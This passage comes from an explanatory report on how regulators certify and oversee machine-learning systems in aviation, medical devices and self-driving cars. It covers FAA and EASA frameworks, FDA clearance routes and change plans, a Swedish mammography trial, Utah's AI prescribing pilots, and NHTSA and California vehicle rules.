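To get around the broken chain, the FAA is exploring with NASA whether developers could argue that a system has three properties instead of following a fixed process. The intended behaviour must be what people want (*intent*), the system must behave as intended (*correctness*), and anything else in it must not cause unacceptable harm (*innocuity*). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. An aircraft-spotting network might pass every test but also report an aircraft whenever sunlight catches a raindrop, a behaviour nobody requested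 or thought to look for. When Luettig and colleagues applied the three properties to their light-recognising network, they found several reasons to doubt their own argument.

Another option is *run-time assurance*, aviation's term for pairing a network with a monitor and a simpler backup. The FAA wants designers to explain why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safety. A good answer is that the backup is safe but less useful. For example, the backup for a learned landing system could always abandon the landing and climb away, so airlines wouldn't want it as the main system.

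*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA report published in June 2026, assesses run-time assurance among other techniques. It concludes that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in assurance and certification, and recommends new AI-specific standards. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so its findings are older than the publication date suggests.

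### Europe's levels and the unfinished standard

EASA wrote general guidance on AI before the FAA did. The guidance classifies AI by how much it does without a person (EASA, 2026). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the finer divisions.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person (1A), including in making decisions (1B) |
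| 2 | Makes decisions or acts under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with a person |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention, which a person can override (3A) or cannot (3B) |

These levels are separate from the hazard classes, and EASA uses both to decide how much evidence to require. A system that only advises could still cause a catastrophe if a pilot had no time to question its advice.

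In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first draft regulatory material on AI, partly to align aviation with the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Makers would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions and keep monitoring the system in service. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not permit learning during operation.

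The proposal is some way from taking effect. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not answered the comments as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. It had also yet to publish a follow-up proposal, which is meant to connect the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 regulations and frameworks that the agency plans to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling.

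EASA's technical guidance is moving ahead of its rules. In June 2026, the agency released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, which includes operations where the person is remote or absent, and covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) (EASA, 2026).

Companies can seek certification before all this is finished. EASA says it already applies its earlier concept papers to certification projects through *special conditions*, which are requirements written for a particular product. In October 2024 its AI programme manager said the framework would enable a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). For the higher levels, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level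 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects Level 3B in 2050. These later dates are guesses, especially given how fast AI is developing.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It also considers a system unsuitable for aircraft if nobody can follow its reasoning. Applied strictly, that standard would exclude most neural networks, however well they performed.

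A joint American and European standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is the document most likely to fill the gap in method. A committee of companies, authorities and universities has worked on it since 2019. The standard treats the model and its data processing as a single unit and sets requirements for data and performance in place of the missing chain. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee reported about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The target has since moved to 31 December, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a meeting due on 7 December.

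Publication will help only some applicants, because the first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and then fixed, and it applies only up to level C. A network that helps to recognise other aircraft while the pilot also looks for them might qualify, but one that lands an airliner unaided would not, because its failure could be catastrophic.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

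The 737 MAX crashes involved software that engineers had written to a specification, not a neural network. The case is still relevant because the aircraft had passed the full approval process, and because it shows how authorities ground an aircraft they have already approved.

The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down in certain manoeuvres by moving the horizontal tail, so that the MAX would handle like older 737s. It acted on the reading of a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing raised the most that MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a faulty sensor and the confusing alerts it would cause.

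The FAA delegated much of the checking. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to confirm on the agency's behalf that a design complies with regulations, and it had let Boeing approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS. In October 2019, a review by aviation authorities from several countries found that separate groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's importance hard to see.

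On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

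China's authority grounded the aircraft the next day, and Indonesia's soon followed. EASA grounded it on 12 March, while the FAA, which had approved the design and knew the most about it, was still publicly defending its airworthiness. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the crashes. An authority that grounds an aircraft it approved also admits that it may have made a mistake, so the authorities that had relied on the FAA's judgement had less to lose by acting early.

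The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after twenty months. It required MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and never overpower a pilot pulling on the controls. Airlines also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors, make a check flight with each stored aircraft and train pilots in a simulator. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers. EASA allowed flights again in January 2021 after its own review, while Chinese airlines resumed passenger service only in 2023.

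MCAS could be traced from requirement to code, but that did not prevent the crashes. The worst mistakes came earlier, in the hazard classification and the assumption about how pilots would respond. Even a perfect method for assuring neural networks would not change those steps. Delegating certification work to the manufacturer would also be harder to defend for learned components, because few people at either the manufacturer or the authority have experience with them. The FAA does plan, in its roadmap, to involve its own staff directly in AI projects.

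### Which explanations hold up

The lack of a method explains much of the delay. Authorities do approve automation whose failure could kill everyone on board, such as the systems that have landed airliners in fog for decades. They approved those systems because engineers could show how they worked. They approved ACAS X for much the same reason, even though its design drew on recorded data.

Severity matters mainly because tests can support the failure rate allowed for a minor function but not a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours. Software with no safety effect has no DO-178C objectives to meet, so neither severity nor the missing method can explain an absence of learned components from entertainment systems. Cost and weak demand are likelier reasons. Luettig and colleagues similarly argue that simple, low-risk uses are the easiest to certify but may not earn back the expense.

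Long product lives would slow adoption even if a certification method existed. The first 737 flew in 1967, and an airliner often stays in service for 25 years or more. The FAA expects the developer of a learned system to consider the conditions it will meet throughout that life, which are hard to cover in a training set. ACAS X is a good indication of the normal pace, because none of the time it took went on certifying a neural network. Research began around 2008, and the main American standard came out in 2018. EASA did not propose introducing a version into European airspace until 2023, according to its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*.

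Airliners crash so rarely that there is less reason to hurry learned components into them. Early release of automated cars could save many lives because human drivers kill so many people. But between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person, so a learned component on an airliner could prevent few deaths and could easily cause more than it prevents. Small private aircraft crash far more often, and a device that spots traffic or finds a runway could do more good there. The FAA also accepts more risk for these aircraft, so they are a sensible place to start.

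Learned components enter aircraft more slowly than they enter aviation as a whole. The FAA, which both operates and regulates US air traffic control, had a new AI-driven tool for that work by October 2026. Democrats in Congress wanted the government's auditors to review how the agency had assessed the risks, according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026).

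Some in the industry complain that the obstacle is uncertainty about which methods will be accepted, and the FAA partly agrees. Its advisory committee asked in 2022 for a roadmap to reduce that uncertainty, which the roadmap describes as a barrier to adoption. A company can negotiate criteria for its own product, but it cannot estimate the cost before it starts, and an investor may not wait to find out. The authorities want experience from real projects before they commit to a general method, but the uncertainty discourages those projects.

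The authorities could break this circle by paying part of the cost of the first low-risk projects and publishing the criteria and test results, since the first company has little reason to pay for experience that will benefit later applicants. This would be better than publishing a method sooner, because an untried method could lead the authorities to approve unsafe systems consistently.

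## Medical devices: clearance, trials and pre-agreed changes

Medicine has adopted machine-learning systems much faster than aviation has. By September 2026 the FDA, the US regulator, had listed 1,614 authorised medical devices that use AI, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three quarters are for radiology (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026).

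Radiology suits machine learning because a company can test its software on thousands of stored scans with known diagnoses. A doctor usually looks at the scan too, and can catch the software's mistakes before they affect treatment. The FDA also asks for less than an aviation authority does. It looks mainly at how often the output is right, and doesn't expect anyone to trace a network's weights back to a requirement.

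### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). The class largely determines what a company must submit before it can sell a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most Class I devices need no review, and all other devices take one of three routes.

| Route | Devices | What the company must show | Usual evidence |
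|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II, with a similar device already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one | Bench tests, including runs on stored patient data |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on the market | General rules, plus special ones written for this type of device, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective | Bench tests, often with a clinical study |
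| Premarket approval | Class III | The device itself is reasonably safe and effective | Usually clinical trials |

Suppose a company has trained a network to spot collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and a competitor already sells software that does this. The company tests its network on 1,000 stored X-rays that a panel of radiologists has diagnosed. The network finds 91% of the collapsed lungs, and the competitor's published figure is 90%. If the two products have the same intended use and the new one raises no new kind of safety question, the FDA can clear it through its 510(k) process. The company doesn't have to do prospective testing, which means recruiting patients and following what happens to them, so the FDA can clear the network before anyone has checked whether doctors who use it treat collapsed lungs any sooner.

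FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2025 (96%) had come through 510(k). This route is cheaper and quicker than the others, and it gets easier to use over time because each cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next one. As a result, few AI devices reach the market with strong clinical evidence. IntuitionLabs summarises a review of 691 of these devices, in which a randomised trial was cited for only 1.6% and patient outcomes were reported for fewer than 1%.

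A 510(k) comparison is a version of the "at least as safe as the one it replaces" criterion, but it compares the product with another product instead of with the doctor who would otherwise do the work alone. Standards can also slip along a chain of comparisons. If reviewers accepted each product as equivalent when its detection rate was one percentage point below that of the product before it, the first in a chain could find 90% of collapsed lungs and the tenth only 81%.

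De Novo is for the first device of its kind, and the evidence can be much stronger. In 2018 the FDA used this route for IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and indicates whether a family doctor should refer the patient, without a specialist looking at the image. The company tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The device correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. Once such a device is on the market, makers of later ones can use 510(k) by comparing their devices with it, but they must also follow the special rules that the FDA wrote for the first.

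None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It is hard to find an existing device that resembles a medical chatbot, or to list everything the chatbot might tell a patient. In March 2026 the FDA gave one such product, from RecovryAI, a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale. The FDA has also asked, in a discussion paper, how it should assess these products before and after they go on sale.

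### Software that escapes review

The FDA can only review software that counts as a medical device, and in 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act excludes hospital administration software, electronic patient records and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle without claiming to treat disease. It also excludes some *clinical decision support*, which is software that advises health professionals.

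Decision-support software doesn't need FDA review if it advises a professional who can independently check the basis for its recommendation, and if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals. For example, a program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's blood results, and shows the guideline it relied on, can be sold without review. The collapsed-lung network needs review because it analyses an image. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exclusion either.

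In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce its requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also treats a wider range of wearable products as wellness gadgets. In *AI as health care*, Scott, Prebula and Kontos, lawyers at a firm that advises device makers, welcome the relaxed oversight of tools whose output a clinician can review.

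The exclusion relies on the clinician as the safeguard, which is weaker protection than it sounds. A doctor with eight minutes for each patient may not check the basis for a recommendation even when able to, especially if the last fifty were right. The developer also decides first whether its own software is a device, which comes close to self-certification for software near the boundary.

Congress and the FDA could exempt more types of device from 510(k) review. The law already lets the FDA exempt a type of Class II device, and the Congressional Research Service notes that several types of AI radiology software had been under consideration for exemption.

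### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. Larger changes normally need a new submission, which is awkward for a company that wants to retrain its network every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed companies to include a predetermined change control plan in a device's submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes listed in it without a new submission for each one.

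The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan contain a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their likely effects. The guidance applies to all three routes.

In a hypothetical example, the collapsed-lung software does worse on images from portable X-ray machines, so the company plans to retrain it on more of those images.

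1. The company describes this change in its original submission.
2. It specifies a test on 600 X-rays from patients whose images it has never used in training. Half show a collapsed lung.
3. It sets the pass mark. The new version must find at least 90% of the collapsed lungs, raise no more false alarms than the old one, and lose no more than 3 percentage points on either type of machine.
4. The FDA authorises the device and the plan together.
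5. A year later, the company retrains the network and runs the test.

| Collapsed lungs found | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Portable machines | 160 of 200 (80%) | 191 of 200 (95.5%) |
| Fixed machines | 94 of 100 (94%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| All machines | 254 of 300 (85%) | 279 of 300 (93%) |

The new version finds 25 more collapsed lungs but loses 6 points on fixed machines, so the company can't release it under the plan. The company can retrain the software and try again, preferably on fresh images to avoid fitting it to the test, or ask the FDA to approve the new version separately. Without the condition about each type of machine, a hospital with only fixed machines would have received an update that made its software worse.

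A real update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, followed similar rules. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The company also had to show that the update was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

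The plan covers only the changes it specifies. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that such a plan doesn't give general permission for autonomous learning, new uses or swapping in a different model. To use its software on newborn babies, the company would need to make a new submission.

Few companies have used the option. Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan for pre-agreed changes (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, an assessment of their impact and a way of notifying users. Some plans may contain elements that the public documents omit.

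Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. Timing probably explains some of the low uptake, since the FDA issued its first final guidance only in December 2024. Companies also don't need a plan for minor changes, because a cleared device needs a new 510(k) only if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or alters the intended use. A plan also requires a company to know what it will want to change before it sells the device. The study counts devices with plans, so it can't show how much each of these explanations contributes.

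### Who can order a recall

The FDA can order a recall under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act only if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm to health. It must first order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. It may extend the order to a recall only after giving the company an opportunity for a hearing. The recall can't take the device away from individual patients, or from hospitals if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it in use.

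In practice nearly all recalls are voluntary, and the FDA's power to order one works mainly as a threat, much as car regulators' power does in the United States. The company usually hears about a problem first, and it can act on a suspicion, whereas the FDA needs evidence that would hold up at a hearing. Waiting for an order would also expose the company to more lawsuits and worse publicity, and the FDA can go to court to have products seized. For software, the recall may be only an update that takes an afternoon to install. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report it to the FDA within ten working days.

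Somebody has to notice the problem first, and a learned system can get worse without any single failure that looks like a fault. Suppose a clinic sees 80 women with breast cancer each year, and a new X-ray machine reduces the share of cancers its software finds from 80% to 74%, or from 64 to 59. Chance alone changes that count by several from year to year, so the clinic would be unlikely to notice the drop, and none of the five additional women whose cancers were missed would know that the old machine might have led to an earlier diagnosis. Pooling results from fifty clinics could reveal the change.

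The FDA doesn't yet have a settled way to measure how AI devices perform in real use. In September 2025 it asked for comments on how to do this, including what should trigger a fresh assessment. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, expect that the agency may in future require a monitoring plan before it authorises a device. Congress has separately told the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to monitor devices after release.

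### What strong evidence looks like

A large Swedish trial of breast screening shows how much more a company or health service can find out. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that, between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

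The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. This is a better measure than the number of cancers found, because a missed cancer harms the patient. The researchers decided in advance to count the AI method as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
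|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial only just ruled out the 20% rise. The trial is good evidence that the method is not much worse than two radiologists, but it doesn't establish that the method prevents interval cancers. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, which would be a good reason to adopt the method even if it were only as safe as two radiologists.

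The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening, not from preventing interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, the 80 extra cancers found at screening would have raised the share of cancers found at screening to about 78%. Finding those extra cancers helps women only if the cancers would later have become dangerous. Some breast cancers never do, and treating them is harmful.

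*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The improvement also appeared for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts, which are more likely to be harmless. This is encouraging, but later screening rounds would be a better test, because fewer dangerous cancers should turn up in the AI group if the software is finding them early.

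The researchers also checked for harm during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that after the first 80,033 women, screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. If detection had fallen sharply, the researchers would have known years before the final result.

The trial covers one product in one country, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so it doesn't support letting software clear women unaided. It also tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which the maker has since replaced. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one,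 and they did about equally well on interval cancers. The update looks at least as good, but a study of old images can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Trials of other software will keep facing this problem if they take as long as this one, which published its result nearly five years after the first woman took part.

Transpara was on sale before the trial began. The trial's evidence was mainly for the health services deciding whether to use Transpara, and they can reasonably demand more than a regulator does.

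### Why driving has so few trials like this

Cancer is common enough among women at screening for a trial to count cases. Each group of about 53,000 women had several hundred. By contrast, if 53,000 Americans each travelled 13,000 miles a year in self-driving cars, they would cover about 690 million miles. At the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, seven or eight people would die in a year, too few for a trial to detect a 20% improvement.

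A trial could count crashes instead, because the same group would have about 1,300 reported crashes a year if the cars were as safe as human drivers, enough to detect a 20% difference. A carmaker could run such a trial cheaply for a braking feature by switching the feature on remotely in a randomly chosen half of its cars. But a trial of crashes would not answer the question about deaths.

Consent is also harder to get on the road. A woman can decline to join a screening trial that puts her own health at risk, but pedestrians near a self-driving car have no such choice. The Swedish researchers could keep a radiologist involved in every woman's screening, whereas a driverless car has nobody on board to check each decision before the car acts on it.

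### Staged release in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets software from Nolla Health diagnose acne and issue a first prescription. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their faces. The software can prescribe only a short list of creams and gels. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

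The pilot is a staged release. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
- Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards.
- After that, they check a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out slightly different terms. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To leave that stage, the software must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition that should rule a patient out. The last stage requires a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions.

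Results from a hundred patients can't establish much about the hard stops. If ten of them should have been turned away and the software caught all ten, it could still be missing a quarter of such cases, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in an interview for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Ordinary code can also enforce some of the stops, such as the one on age, and engineers can check that code against a written rule. Other stops depend on how the software grades a photograph, or on a patient answering honestly. This is probably enough for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly mild, but it wouldn't be for heart drugs.

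The company and the state chose the thresholds together. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, outside clinicians comment on them, and Utah's AI office and the state's licensing division must both approve them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes a meeting where the office and the applicant negotiate terms. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) incorporates the company's final proposal, including its safety protocol, and states that the agreement is not an endorsement. The state publishes its agreements, so outsiders can at least see what the company has to achieve.

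The physicians who oversee medical licences have had less influence than they wanted. In an earlier pilot, Utah let software from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April recommended suspending it immediately. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) described each agreement as a controlled test. The state has since tightened one of the thresholds. Physicians originally had to check each renewal in advance until Doctronic had filled 250 prescriptions in total, and now they must do so until it has filled 250 in each group of medicines. The board also has a working group that comments on new proposals, including Nolla's, but it has no veto.

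The state can end the agreement for the Nolla pilot at any time and for any reason, and the agreement expires after twelve months unless the state extends it. If the software misses a benchmark, it stays at its current stage. The company must report a severe injury, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Because patients still get treated, pausing the system causes little disruption, and officials should be more willing to do it.

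But the automatic pause depends on the company learning about the harm. A bad reaction to a cream appears within days, and the weekly check-ins would probably catch it. A basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, can look like a spot that won't heal. If the software treated one as acne, the patient might not find out for months, and by then physicians might be checking only one prescription in ten.

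## Road vehicles: self-certification, permits and suspension

Software that drives a car can go on sale in the United States without any federal official examining it, whereas software that prescribes acne cream in Utah has to meet benchmarks that state officials approved in advance. The carmaker certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the federal safety agency, NHTSA, acts later if the car proves to have a dangerous defect. States can also require permits, and California's rules are the most detailed.

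### What American carmakers certify

The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and air bags, but none tests how well a car drives itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) points out that regulators wrote the standards with human drivers in mind. Companies and researchers also haven't agreed on how to evaluate automated driving.

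NHTSA has defended the arrangement because it leaves room for innovation. Carmakers may add new technology if it doesn't interfere with the standards or create an unreasonable risk, and the agency can study it and make it compulsory later. Carmakers introduced air bags and electronic stability control this way. But a few crash tests provide far more information about an air bag than about driving software.

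A driverless car can break the standards by lacking a brake pedal, but no standard requires it to recognise a school bus. Companies can apply for an exemption, as Amazon's driverless-taxi company Zoox did successfully in 2026. In September NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had skipped this process when it put its Cybercab taxis into service in Austin, according to the blog Techdirt. The agency has proposed dropping the brake-pedal rule for cars that no human will ever drive.

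NHTSA also wants to write its first standards for how automated vehicles drive. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, said in an interview carried by Claims Journal that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, a September 2026 announcement, repeats the plan. The first step, which NHTSA planned for October 2026, is only a request for comments.

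Morrison calls for tests objective enough for a maker to be certain whether its car passes. That would help honest makers plan. NHTSA could publish the type of scene and the pass mark but keep the exact scenes secret to stop makers from tuning their software to the test.

### The crash-reporting order

Nobody has to approve the software beforehand, so NHTSA relies on reports of its failures. The agency's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash if its system had handed back control just before impact.

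The order uses a scale from the engineering body SAE International. This scale is unrelated to EASA's levels for aircraft. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain. A Level 5 car would need no driver anywhere, but nobody sells one yet.

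| What happened | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | No report for this alone | Report within five days |
| More than $1,000 of damage, or less if the automated car hit something | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
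| A near miss | No report | No report |

The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including an unverified news story. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2021, NHTSA initially required companies to report serious crashes within one day, but it later extended the deadline.

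Several commenters asked NHTSA to change the order when it came up for renewal. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency calls the order an early-warning mechanism but declines to add near misses because reporting them would burden the companies. It estimates the present burden at 19,208 hours a year across all the companies. That is roughly ten people working full time, so there seems to be room for some more reporting. The agency plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder to withdraw. The companies' duty to report under the order currently ends in April 2028.

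NHTSA's order would not have required anyone to report the imagined taxi's near miss with the first road worker, whatever the taxi's level of automation. The agency would have had to learn about it from a complaint or the news.

### How NHTSA gets a recall

Under the U.S. Code, a compulsory recall takes three steps:

1. NHTSA investigates and makes an initial decision that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a standard. It sends the maker its evidence and publishes a notice.
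2. The maker can argue that there is no defect, or that the defect doesn't affect safety. Anyone else with an interest can comment too.
3. If NHTSA still finds a defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and fix the vehicles.

This procedure doesn't take the vehicles off the road during a dispute. Makers usually issue a recall before it reaches that stage. The law also requires a maker to report a defect once it learns of the defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety. The maker is therefore the first to judge whether its vehicles have safety defects, as well as whether they comply.

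NHTSA looks for defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and such a defect is easier to show when a part breaks. In the imagined crash, every part worked as built, and no standard limits how often a car may overlook a road worker. NHTSA would have to argue that the network's failures were common or serious enough to be unreasonable, and the company could reply that human drivers hit road workers too. The difficulty of proving a defect probably makes NHTSA slower to use its power over defects, but it hasn't made that power useless. Makers do recall driving software for such behaviour, as Waymo did after its cars drove through construction zones.

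### California's permits

California also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", but there a company must satisfy the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its driverless cars pose no such risk before it can run them commercially. If the evidence is too weak, the company doesn't get a permit, whereas federal law would let the car stay on sale.

California's DMV has issued permits for testing with a safety driver since 2014 and for driverless cars since 2018. By June 2026, 36 companies could test with a driver and six without, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A separate state body, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may run a taxi service.

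New rules of 28 April 2026 required companies to go through three stages in order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the distances. The line between light and heavy vehicles is about 10,000 pounds, or 4.5 tonnes.

| Stage | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
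| Testing without a driver | Another 50,000 miles | Another 500,000 miles |
| Commercial use | After 100,000 miles in all | After 1 million miles in all, at least 200,000 of them in California |

California had barred heavy automated vehicles from its roads until then. By the rule of three, the required distances are far too short to show anything about deaths, but they do keep out companies whose cars have driven very little outside a test track.

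The DMV will therefore base most of its judgement on the safety case, which every applicant must now submit. The case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV will assess its substance, with outside experts if necessary. The law firm Covington contrasts this with NHTSA's voluntary safety self-assessments, which tend to be high-level descriptions of the product and which the agency neither approves nor comments on. Companies objected that the state's requirements went beyond the industry's own standards and that outside experts might leak their secrets. The DMV rejected the first objection and offered confidentiality contracts to address the second.

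Covington also notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". The DMV must approve a testing application that is "sufficient", but it decides what counts as sufficient. California therefore has a decision-maker and a procedure but no stated acceptance criterion. This lets the DMV learn from early cases, but a company it turns down will find it hard to tell what would have been enough. The DMV could fix much of this problem by publishing the reasons for its decisions.

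A permit covers a particular way of operating. Seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days the cars run, require a modified permit and may require more test miles and a revised safety case. Companies have no general equivalent of the FDA's pre-agreed change plans.

### Restrictions short of suspension

Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and according to the State Assembly it acted against two companies. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road sign in 2021 after a rounding error shut down its driving system. NHTSA addressed the fault by accepting a recall that corrected the code in three vehicles, while the DMV considered whether the company should be testing at all and withdrew its permit.

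Such a severe power is hard to use on moderate evidence. When the driverless-taxi company Cruise had a run of incidents in August 2023, the DMV could not order a smaller fleet and had to persuade Cruise to halve it voluntarily. The department can now impose restrictions itself. It can:

- cut the number of cars, either everywhere or in one area
- limit the places, types of road, speeds or weather in which they run
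- shorten their hours
- require a test driver or other staff on board in certain conditions.

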